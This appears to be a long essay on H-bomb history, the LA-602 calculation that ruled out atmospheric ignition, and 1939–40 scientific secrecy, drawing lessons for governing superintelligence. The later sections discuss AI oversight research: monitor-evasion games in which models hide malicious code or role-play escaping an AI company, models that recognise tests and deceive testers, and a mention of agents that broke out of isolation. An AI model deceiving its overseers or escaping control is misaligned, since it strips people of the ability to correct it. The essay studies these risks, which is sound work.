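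Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the options before him, but somebody should have given him more options. Nobody presented the Fermi and Rabi proposal to him as a policy he could adopt. No official asked the two physicists to elaborate on it, and they did not press it themselves. Secrecy was a major reason for this. George Kennan, the State Department's senior planner, was advising on the H-bomb without knowing how many atomic bombs his country had. The advisory committee had asked for enough declassification to allow a public statement, but Truman deliberately settled the matter before a public debate could force his decision.

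### The 1951 design and "technically sweet"

Truman had ordered a weapon that nobody knew how to make. The physicist Hans Bethe, who worked on it, testified in 1954 that there had been no clear technical programme to follow in January 1950. He said new calculations then showed that the previous autumn's optimism was "very shaky" (Bethe, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

The original idea was to use a fission bomb to light one end of a mass of hydrogen fuel and let the fusion spread along it. This would have needed a large amount of tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen that reactors produce, and with any realistic amount the burning would have died out. In spring 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better design. As Wellerstein and Geist (2017) explain in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, it puts a fission bomb at one end of a heavy case and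 a separate capsule of fusion fuel at the other. The bomb's radiation fills the case and crushes the capsule to many times its normal density, which ignites the fuel. Ulam had suggested the two stages, and Teller suggested crushing the capsule with radiation instead of the explosive shock.

Oppenheimer's opposition to the programme softened. At his hearing he said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb. He described the 1949 version of the Super as a tortured thing, and could not imagine that the committee would have written its report in the same tone had it known then what it knew by early 1951.

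People usually quote Oppenheimer's remark as a confession that curiosity overrides conscience, and it does read that way. But the annex he signed objected that the weapon might become one of genocide, and elegant physics doesn't answer that objection. The annex had also assumed that the weapon could well work. A better reason to reconsider in 1951 was that if Americans had found a workable design, Soviet physicists could find one too, so abstaining looked riskier than it had when the whole idea might fail. When he made the remark, Oppenheimer was also defending himself against the charge that he had obstructed the H-bomb, which gave him some reason to stress how far he had changed his mind.

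Oppenheimer's testimony is a warning to advocates of restraint. Some of the committee's resistance had rested on the difficulty of the project, and that resistance faded once the technical problem was solved. A researcher who opposes superintelligence partly because current methods look unpromising might feel differently after a breakthrough.

### The attempt to stop the first test

Oppenheimer had not given up on restraint altogether. In April 1952 the State Department appointed him to a panel of consultants on disarmament, together with Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war. The first test of the Teller-Ulam design was due that November, and Bush was convinced that the months before it were the last chance to keep such weapons out of the world.

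The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that on 6 May Bush suggested the United States agree not to test an H-bomb if the Soviet Union gave the same assurance. Washington would find out whether Moscow kept its word without having to send inspectors into Soviet territory. Bush called this an illustration, not a firm proposal. John Ferguson, a State Department official, was doubtful because the United States had insisted, ever since its failed 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, that disarmament must begin with disclosure and inspection. An agreement without either would suggest that they were not essential.

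Ferguson's objection was about consistency in negotiation, not the merits of the idea. A test ban could work without inspectors because nobody could be confident of having an H-bomb without testing one, and nobody could hide the test. Bundy adds that a test ban, unlike a ban on research, would have let both countries continue theoretical work, so neither would have had to trust the other to stop.

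A country could learn a lot about another country's bomb from a distance. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, and within a month Bethe, Fermi and two colleagues had analysed the fallout. According to Wellerstein and Geist, they could tell that the bomb used enriched uranium, that a substantial part of the reaction was fusion, and that it was not a Teller-Ulam design.

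The proposal still had weaknesses. Boosted fission bombs also involve some fusion, and the United States had already tested one in 1951, so negotiators would have had to draw a line by yield or design. A test was also slightly less necessary than the committee had supposed. When Soviet designers first tried a two-stage bomb in 1955, the yield came within about 10 percent of their best estimate. However, they had learned a lot from earlier fusion tests, and few generals would rely on an untested bomb in a war.

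Bush privately made the case to Acheson for postponing the test so that a ban could be negotiated. The charges against Oppenheimer in 1954 included joining Bush in this effort. Acheson would not try to change a plan with so much technical success and political support behind it, and no one asked Truman for a delay. The test, called Mike, took place on 1 November 1952, three days before the presidential election, and destroyed the Pacific island where it was held.

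Nobody knows whether Stalin would have agreed to a ban, and as Bundy says, neither government ever asked the other. Stalin had reasons to refuse. His government had by then scheduled its own thermonuclear test for March 1953, and a ban would have left the Americans with a design that his physicists had not yet found.

### York's argument that the United States could have waited

Supporters of Truman's decision used to point out that the first Soviet thermonuclear test came only nine months after the American Mike test. Strauss concluded that any delay would have left the United States at the Soviet Union's mercy. York based his reply on what the two sides had actually tested.

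| Date | Test | Country | Type | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | Mike | United States | Two-stage H-bomb design; an 80-ton apparatus, not a usable weapon | 10.4 megatons |
| November 1952 | King | United States | Fission only | 500 kilotons |
| 12 August 1953 | "Joe 4" | Soviet Union | Single stage, with about 20 percent of its energy from fusion; deliverable by aircraft | 400 kilotons |
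| 1 March 1954 | Bravo | United States | Two-stage, with solid fuel; adaptable for aircraft | 15 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | RDS-37 | Soviet Union | Two-stage; dropped from an aircraft | 1.6 megatons |

A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is the energy of a million tons. Bravo's yield was more than double the six megatons its designers had expected, according to a caption in the reissue of Bethe (1950), *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb*. The Soviet designers had halved the power of RDS-37 to protect people nearby.

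The Soviet test of 1953 had a smaller yield than King, a pure fission bomb. York therefore counts RDS-37 as the first Soviet superbomb, three years after Mike and some 20 months after Bravo. He then describes two alternative worlds in which Truman followed the advisory committee and Stalin ignored the American example.

In both scenarios, the United States keeps improving fission bombs and has King by November 1952. The Soviet Union tests its 400-kiloton bomb in August 1953, as it really did. American analysts see that it is partly thermonuclear, and Washington starts a crash programme. The real programme took just under three years from Truman's announcement to the Mike test. At the same speed, the Americans would have reached an equivalent test in April 1956. York thinks better computers and the results of the boosting tests could have made them faster, perhaps ready by September 1955.

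The hypothetical worlds differ in when the Soviet Union gets the superbomb. In the worst plausible case, it does so in November 1955, as it actually did, and the United States is between two months ahead and five months behind. In the case York considers most probable, Soviet designers have no American superbomb test to spur them on and need until 1957 or 1958, so the United States still gets the superbomb first.

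He argues that a gap of five months would have mattered little, because a country usually needs several years to get from a first test to a large number of weapons. In the meantime the United States had many atomic bombs, including some as powerful as King. A rough calculation supports his argument. The area that a blast devastates grows with about the two-thirds power of its energy. Mike had some 20 times the energy of King, so it would have devastated only seven or eight times the area, and eight bombs like King would have done about as much damage.

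York also thought that delay might have allowed the superbomb to be stopped. The decisive ideas for building it might not have come until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and both were more interested in arms limitation than Truman and Stalin had been. He put the chance that they would have stopped it at much less than even, but considered that chance worth a small risk.

Bundy accepts York's technical case but rejects the political one. He argues that a president who had refused the H-bomb and then had to announce a Soviet breakthrough would have suffered terrible political damage, even if the country was still safe. This is a serious objection to unilateral restraint in a democracy, but it has less force against the Fermi and Rabi pledge, because a president whose rival had broken a public promise could have blamed the rival.

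### Sakharov's judgement and the Soviet archives

Andrei Sakharov, the physicist whose ideas lay behind both Soviet designs, thought that the American advocates of restraint had misjudged Stalin. He wrote in his memoirs, published in 1990, that nothing would have dissuaded the Soviet leadership from going ahead. It would have seen an American halt as a trick or as a sign of stupidity or weakness, and either way would have exploited it as soon as it could. Sakharov had by then spent decades as a dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize, so he had no interest in excusing the Soviet government.

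This is strong evidence against the majority's hope that an example would change Soviet behaviour. It doesn't refute York, who assumes that Stalin would have ignored the example. Sakharov could be right that the Soviet Union would have pressed on, and York could still be right that the United States could safely have let it.

Sakharov knew the weapons programme from the inside but had no part in the Kremlin's decisions of 1949. In 1996 German Goncharov, who had worked on RDS-37, used Soviet archives to reconstruct the programme's history, and his findings complicate Sakharov's account a little. In 1948 the government had assigned physicists, including Sakharov, to study whether an H-bomb was feasible. By mid-1949 they had recommendations ready for a larger effort. According to Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates*, the leaders then put off any new decision until Truman's announcement of 31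 January 1950. A Soviet committee took up the subject within four days, and on 26 February the government ordered the development of a thermonuclear bomb.

The American decision came before the Soviet one and probably hastened it. This gives some support to the advisory committee, whose members had been reluctant to see their country "take the initiative in precipitating this development". But it is not evidence that Stalin would have gone without the hydrogen bomb. When the United States decided, only five months had passed since the first Soviet atomic test. Soviet research teams were already at work, and a government can delay a decision for a few months without having doubts about it.

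The archives also bear on York's guess that Soviet designers would have needed longer without American tests to guide them. He thought that fallout from the Mike test might have given them a clue to its design. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued in a 1990 article, reissued by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), that the debris may well have revealed the essential secret, which was that the fuel burned under strong compression. They pointed out that British scientists learned this from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test.

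The Soviet record does not fit that theory well. In January 1954, more than a year after Mike, Sakharov and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich were still proposing to compress the fusion fuel with hot gas from the fission bomb, and did not yet see that radiation could compress it. Wellerstein and Geist find nothing in the declassified documents to suggest that the Soviet scientists had any insight into American designs. Even after the scientists had their own two-stage bomb, they were unsure whether the American ones worked the same way.

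But American tests helped the Soviet team in a simpler way. According to Goncharov, reports of Bravo convinced them that there was a practical way to build very large bombs. Neither of the designs they had been pursuing could be the answer, which left a two-stage design, and within two months they had the idea of using radiation. York was therefore right that American success spurred them on, though probably wrong about the fallout. It is hard to guess how long they would have taken otherwise, since some of them had been looking for a two-stage design since before Mike.

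York could not have known that by August 1955 the Soviet Union also had a much larger version of its 1953 bomb ready for testing. It had a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons and did not need the two-stage design. The government shelved it only because RDS-37 was expected to be better and cheaper. Even in York's most probable world, then, the Soviet Union could well have exploded a megaton-class bomb before the United States did. That bomb would have used large amounts of scarce materials, and American fission bombs would still have been a deterrent. York's main conclusion holds, but with a smaller margin of safety and a worse political shock than he allowed for.

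### Whether H-bombs made the world worse

All this matters only if the world would have been better off without the hydrogen bomb. In a 1955 speech, Winston Churchill saw "an immense gulf" between the atomic bomb, which he thought people could still control, and the hydrogen bomb. Yet he also suggested that safety might be "the sturdy child of terror". On this view, the H-bomb made war between great powers so obviously suicidal that nobody would start one. Goncharov thinks that nuclear weapons did make such a war impossible. Even Bundy grants that avoiding H-bombs might not have been "an unmixed blessing", because some features of thermonuclear warheads can help a moderate policy of deterrence.

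Deterrence requires a terrible weapon, but it is much less clear that it required the hydrogen bomb. By the mid-1950s both sides could have had hundreds of fission bombs, each many times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and anything larger would probably not have deterred a leader willing to risk those. The best argument for the hydrogen bomb is that it made large yields possible in smaller, less expensive weapons. RDS-37, a Soviet two-stage bomb, used about a quarter of the nuclear explosive material of the big single-stage bomb it displaced and could have been made much more powerful. Such designs let engineers put high-yield warheads on missiles small enough to hide in submarines, and a country whose missiles can survive a surprise attack has less reason to fire first.

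The same economy made it affordable to build arsenals that could destroy whole countries many times over. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists suggested in 1994 that the H-bomb may have exposed the world to a level of annihilation that it could otherwise have avoided or delayed. The absence of a third world war does not show that H-bombs were needed to keep the peace, because fission bombs alone might have kept it. H-bombs probably added a little to deterrence and a great deal to the harm that would follow if deterrence failed. If so, the advisory committee was right to want to avoid them.

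### What carries over to AI

The Fermi and Rabi proposal is the best precedent in this history for an agreement on superintelligence, because it did not require either side to trust the other. An H-bomb test scatters radioactive debris across borders, so each side could detect the other's tests. But a company can train and test an AI model inside a data centre without anybody outside learning what it can do. Other governments might notice the building, the chips and the electricity use, but a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that serves millions of ordinary users. A ban on superintelligence would therefore need inspectors or some technical substitute for them, a requirement Bush was trying to avoid.

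One part of Bush's reasoning does apply to AI. He wanted to act before the first test, because afterwards both governments would know that the weapon worked and neither would give it up. Superintelligence would probably be even harder to give up once it existed, because its developers could copy a finished model at once.

Refusing the H-bomb should have been easier than refusing superintelligence, because the weapon had no civilian market and very few people had to agree. In January 1950 only two governments could seriously attempt an H-bomb, and President Truman could decide for the United States by himself, in seven minutes. The number of governments involved grew once the weapon existed. *John Ward* (2020), a memoir of a physicist who worked on the British bomb, describes how the American Mike test of 1952 and then the Soviet test of 1953 increased the pressure on Britain to build its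 own. Several companies in more than one country are already working towards superintelligence. The United States and China control most of the computing power, so an agreement between them could still cover most of the field. Each would also have to restrain its own companies.

York's argument is the hardest to apply to AI. He could recommend waiting because the United States would have seen a Soviet test, would have had years before the Soviet Union could deploy many weapons, and had atomic bombs to protect it until then. A country that held back from building superintelligence might not know that a rival had succeeded, and the rival could put its system to work within days. Unless the country that waits has another defence, the comparison favours those who want to build first.

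That argument holds only if the danger is a rival's advantage, not the loss of control that Hinton fears most. An H-bomb did nothing until someone decided to use it, so the other side could deter that decision by having an H-bomb of its own. Building an advanced AI first gives a country no protection if a rival's AI escapes its developers' control.

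## The calculation of whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

The builders of the atomic bomb also faced a danger that deterrence could not have prevented. In 1942, three years before the first nuclear explosion, some of them worried that a single bomb, whichever country exploded it, might ignite the air and kill everything on Earth. They calculated that it could not. Some advocates of restraint now argue that before AI developers do something that might end the world, they should likewise show by calculation that it won't.

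### Teller's question and Bethe's answer

About eight physicists were meeting at Berkeley that summer. Teller was already thinking about using an atomic bomb to ignite a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and he asked whether the same heat could ignite the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can form other nuclei and release a lot of energy. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take a train to see his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton, who drove him to a lakeside house in Michigan to discuss it. Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Compton treated the possibility as one of the main arguments for giving the group "a separate place" to work.

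Bethe checked whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely", as he told the journalist John Horgan in a 1991 interview that appears in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He thought Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. According to Bethe, Compton never saw the figures and kept worrying.

Work on the bomb continued in the meantime. Before the first nuclear test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. The length of the flash startled Conant, who briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

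### How LA-602 ruled out ignition

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in LA-602, a classified Los Alamos report of August 1946. Konopinski had worked on the problem during the war, though it is unclear how closely his wartime calculation matched the later one. The physics, which Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain, runs as follows:

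1. The bomb heats the air around it. Nuclei have positive charges and repel each other, so two nitrogen nuclei can touch only if they are moving very fast, which means that the air must be extremely hot.
2. When two of them react, they release up to 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit physicists use for the energy of particles).
3. The fragments hit nearby nuclei and heat them, which can set off more reactions.
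4. The nuclei also lose energy to electrons. A fast electron gives off X-rays when it swerves past a nucleus, and air is transparent to X-rays, so this energy escapes.

The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation carries it away. The three physicists expressed this as a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain.

If the factor is above 1, the hot air cools and the reaction dies out. A star can keep burning because its radiation escapes slowly.

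Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, that every reaction would release the full 17.7 MeV, and that all of this energy would heat other nuclei. Even so, they calculated that at every temperature the air would lose energy faster than the reactions produced it. But they were disquieted that the safety factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy produced, fell as the air got hotter, to a low of about 1.6 at a temperature just above 10 MeV.

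The factor of 1.6 applies at 10 MeV, which corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946) estimated that a bomb of the time would heat the surrounding air or water to about 1 million degrees. The hot region would also have to be large, because otherwise the fragments would fly out of it before they could heat anything. LA-602 considers a ball of air 57 metres in radius. To heat that much air to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to fission more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air, and the three physicists thought that at most 1 percent would. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Radiation leaving a region that size would also take extra energy from the hot electrons, which would cool the air further.

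Bethe used stars as a separate check. At the centre of an ordinary star, at around 20 million degrees, even one of the likelier nuclear reactions takes millions of years to use up its fuel. He calculated that a reaction this slow falls short of an explosion by a factor of at least 10¹⁴. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars also came from theory.

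LA-602 still does not exclude a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and it calls for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, recalled that nobody told them directly why the figures mattered. In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that igniting the oceans would require 20 times as much deuterium as the water contains and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons.

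### The story of Compton's limit

The best-known number in this episode comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in The American Weekly, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage.

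The radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, and Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. He thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. The science writer Philip Ball also notes in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place.

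Bethe's objection is consistent with LA-602, which compares two rates of energy flow and gives no probability. But Bethe had been less absolute in the 1940s. Time quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", and in his 1946 article he wrote that any improved bomb would need its own detailed study before a test. Compton may well have had some limit in mind, but there is no good evidence that anyone calculated a probability and compared it with a limit.

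### Bravo and the chance that a calculation is wrong

Designers at Los Alamos got a different fusion calculation badly wrong, which is why the 1954 Bravo test yielded two and a half times what they expected. The bomb's fuel was a compound of deuterium and two forms of lithium. Lithium-6 turns into tritium when a neutron hits it, and tritium fuses easily with deuterium. Lithium-7 made up more than half the lithium in the bomb, but the designers had claimed that its reaction with neutrons "would not be important", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2015). The fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 as well, which produced more tritium.

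Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* quotes a member of the congressional committee on atomic energy, who said the explosion was so far beyond what people expected that "you might say it was out of control".

The philosopher Toby Ord has set the two calculations side by side. Physicists from the same small community did both, and one of them was wrong. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, treats atmospheric ignition as a case of scientists managing an existential risk. He had drawn the general lesson in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. If an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, that is the chance only if the argument is sound. The overall risk is

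P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed).

Suppose the stated risk is one in a million and there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw. The result then depends on how likely disaster is if the argument fails:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 2 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | about 11 in a million |
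| 1 in 10 | about 101 in a million |

In the bottom row, the possibility of a mistake accounts for 99 percent of the risk. Refining the calculation until it gave a probability of one in a billion would hardly change the total. Reducing the total substantially would require making a mistake less likely, for instance by having independent teams redo the work, or adding a safeguard that does not depend on the argument.

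The case against ignition survives this test well. An error as large as Bravo's would have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6. But the factor was that low only at temperatures some 100,000 times higher than a 1946 bomb could produce in the air, and it was calculated on the assumption that nitrogen was as reactive as its size allowed. Evidence from stars also suggested that the atmosphere would not ignite. Bravo's designers had no comparable margin and had left out a reaction.

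### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called on AI companies to calculate the probability that they would lose control of superintelligence, as the bomb physicists had calculated the probability of igniting the atmosphere. His own estimate of this probability, known as the Compton constant, was 90 percent. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He thought that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

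Tegmark and three of his students had introduced the term in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which also took a first step towards estimating the number. They studied whether a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one that is trying to defeat it. They had language models play four games: a party game about finding a hidden killer, a debate before a judge, a contest to hide or detect malicious code, and a role-played escape from an AI company. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. From the results they estimated how often supervision would succeed against a system 400 points more capable than the original supervisor, even if developers used a chain of intermediate systems, each supervising the next. The success rates were 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 for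 the party game, 10.0 for malicious code and 9.4 for the escape. A judge who tossed a coin would get half the debates right. Tegmark's 90 percent is close to the failure rates in the other three games.

This experiment is useful but not comparable to LA-602. The authors acknowledge that their games are simplified and that the models were deceptive only because the prompts told them to be. They also extrapolated from lines fitted to the models' performance, so the true risk could be higher or lower. In LA-602, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose pessimistic values for every unknown and still found that the reaction would die out. Their result was a limit that holds whatever the true values are.

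The physicists could find a bound because they already knew the laws of the physical process. Where they lacked a measurement, they could use a value that was almost certainly too high. AI researchers have no theory that gives an upper limit on what a system might do. Nitrogen also reacts the same way whether or not it is being tested, whereas a capable AI system might recognize a test and behave differently. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, therefore calls much safety testing circular, because the tests are informative only if the model isn't deceiving the testers, which is one of the things they need to find out.

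The name "Compton constant" also makes Buck's story seem more authoritative than it is. Tegmark's paper gives her figure of three in a million as 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is ten times too high, while the Guardian and Horgan give one in three million, which is about nine times too low. Nobody can check these figures against the original calculation, because there may never have been one.

### Whether a judged risk can guide policy

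Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is a judgement, not a bound. Engels and colleagues cite the same estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a negligible one from LeCun. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people saw such estimates in September 2026, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation post set off a public argument about them.

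Critics say that numbers like these are no basis for policy. Huang complained that Hinton's estimate has no grounding in science. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that forecasters have no record of similar events to count and no theory to calculate from, so their estimates are guesses that look more precise than they are. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a broader objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously but argue that extreme positions about superintelligence weaken the governance of AI.

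Häggström agrees that no reliable probabilities exist but draws the opposite conclusion. His version of Hinton's bus is a taxi whose driver offers to jump an opening bridge, with a 1 percent risk of killing everyone on board. He thinks an AI company has even more reason than the driver to hold back, partly because it doesn't know the odds. In his view, developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

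A government may not need a precise estimate of the risk, though critics are right that nobody should base a law on the difference between 10 percent and 20. Even 10 percent is more than 30,000 times Compton's supposed limit. Engels and colleagues note that the United States requires the chance of core damage at a nuclear reactor to be below one in 10,000 a year, and a damaged core is a far smaller disaster than human extinction. Hinton's estimate could be a thousand times too high and superintelligence would still fail both tests. To justify going ahead, a critic has to argue that the risk is tiny, as LeCun does, and not just that nobody can measure it.

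The advocates' rule of "no bound, no building" would stop nearly everything if applied generally, because nobody can prove a limit on the harm from most new technologies. There has to be a specific reason for suspicion before the rule applies. Teller had one because he could name a reaction in the air that would release energy. Häggström's reasons are that machines could become far more capable than people, that their goals might differ from ours, and that current models already misbehave despite their developers' efforts. These are less definite than Teller's reaction, but they are enough to justify asking for an answer, which nobody yet has for superintelligence, roughly as nobody had one for ignition before Bethe did his calculations.

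The Berkeley physicists kept working at that stage because they needed the answer only by the day of the first test. AI developers could make the same argument if they had an equally clear deadline, but they might pass the dangerous point during an ordinary training run. They would also have to answer the question again for each more capable model. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction from continued AI development. If each new model carried that risk independently, the cumulative chance of extinction would exceed 50 percent with the 35th model.

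### Safety cases

Developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced them, along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. This partly meets what Tegmark and Häggström want, because the developer has to make its argument before it acts.

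A safety case can contain a bound, and the one in LA-602 would serve well. For AI, the evidence is more likely to consist of test results, monitoring and limits on what the model can access. Such evidence supports a claim about one model in one setting, and developers have to revise the claim when either changes. The evidence also depends on assumptions, such as the model not having hidden its abilities, that nobody can replace with a worst-case value. Researchers have proposed a structure for arguing that safeguards would hold even if a powerful model were working against its developers. As of October 2026, nobody had demonstrated a complete case of that kind, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

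Ord's point about flawed arguments therefore matters more for a safety case than it did for LA-602, which had a huge margin for error. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated. A safety case for that test would probably have counted the isolation as a safeguard, much as Bravo's designers had assumed lithium-7 would be inert.

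## Scientists' self-restraint and the race against Germany

In 1939, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to stop his colleagues from publishing the science behind the bomb. He failed that year but largely succeeded in 1940. In between, he helped to start the American bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. People on both sides of the argument about restraint in AI development can therefore cite him as an example.

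### Szilard's campaign in 1939

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. He patented the idea and later gave the patent to the British navy to keep it secret. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart describes how Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his reaction was unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien. Szilard predicted that many people would think it premature to act "until it will be too late to take any action".

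News that uranium nuclei could split reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen. Ord has noticed the same confusion in discussions of AI, where researchers think it conservative to assume that progress will not be faster than expected, and safety specialists that it will be.

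By mid-March, Fermi and Szilard had both found that each fission releases about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. German troops had just occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller argued for withholding the results. Fermi disagreed, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the papers.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris, where Frédéric Joliot-Curie led the only other group doing the same kind of experiment. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the editors would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington supported the plan. Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was feasible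 or that secrecy would work, but went along with it.

### Why Joliot-Curie's group published

The French had already reported in March that fission releases neutrons. They had not yet published how many, which was the figure that mattered most. Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because he had read that the Washington group had given its results to the press. This was a misunderstanding. The Washington physicists had seen only a few stray neutrons that emerge seconds after fission and cannot sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this at once, but Joliot-Curie cabled back that he would publish. On 22 April *Nature* printed his group's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. (The true figure is about 2.5.)

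According to Weart, the French had several reasons for publishing. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his group expected nuclear power long before any bomb. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and have trouble raising money to develop nuclear energy. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees on the fringes of Columbia had proposed. Fermi had written to Joliot-Curie in February without mentioning secrecy. Even if everyone complied, manuscripts circulating in four countries would probably reach Germany.

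So the plan broke down even though only two groups were able to publish the crucial number. Ord connects this period with the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one of several parties can act alone, so the most optimistic party decides for everybody. Fermi avoided it in New York by accepting a vote, but Joliot-Curie had no part in that vote. The problem gets worse with more groups. If each group has an independent 90 percent chance of holding back, two groups will both hold back 81 percent of the time, but ten groups will all hold back only 35 percent of the time.

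The French figure convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and some in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments. German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April. Weart calls the failure of secrecy disastrous, but the secret might not have lasted long anyway. Ord notes that once they knew about fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction independently, within about a week of one another.

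### What secrecy achieved in 1940

Szilard tried again after war broke out in Europe, this time mostly within the United States. In early 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down while absorbing very few of them, because slow neutrons are more likely to split uranium. That spring Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, so graphite would work as a moderator. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually took Szilard's side.

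Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that reactors would make a new fissionable element, now called plutonium. In June the physicist Gregory Breit wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and asked them to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within weeks, and without any government involvement, the committee controlled everything that American journals published on the subject.

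Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because France was collapsing. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The scheme was also easier to run because Breit needed the cooperation of only one country's journals, and nearly all important American physics papers went through the same editor. Authors also gave up less, because Breit expected to publish their work eventually under its original date.

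Weart thought the graphite measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Later in 1940 German physicists measured carbon themselves and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, water made with deuterium, and depended on a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known nuclear physicist, blamed the mistake on his colleague Walther Bothe.

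Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute this story in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024). Bothe's graphite contained more boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, than any that Fermi considered, so it really was unsuitable. American manufacturers could make purer graphite from petroleum coke, while the Germans made theirs from coal. EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program* calls the German choice a rational response to the materials available.

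If that is right, the Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that pure graphite works, but they still would not have had any. They might not even have noticed the figure. Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, according to Ord, and the Germans apparently missed them. German physicists also worked out the plutonium route for themselves by July 1940, about two months after Turner. Secrecy may have delayed Germany, but there is little evidence that it kept Germany from building the bomb. It also tipped off Soviet scientists, who noticed that well-known physicists had stopped publishing and guessed why.

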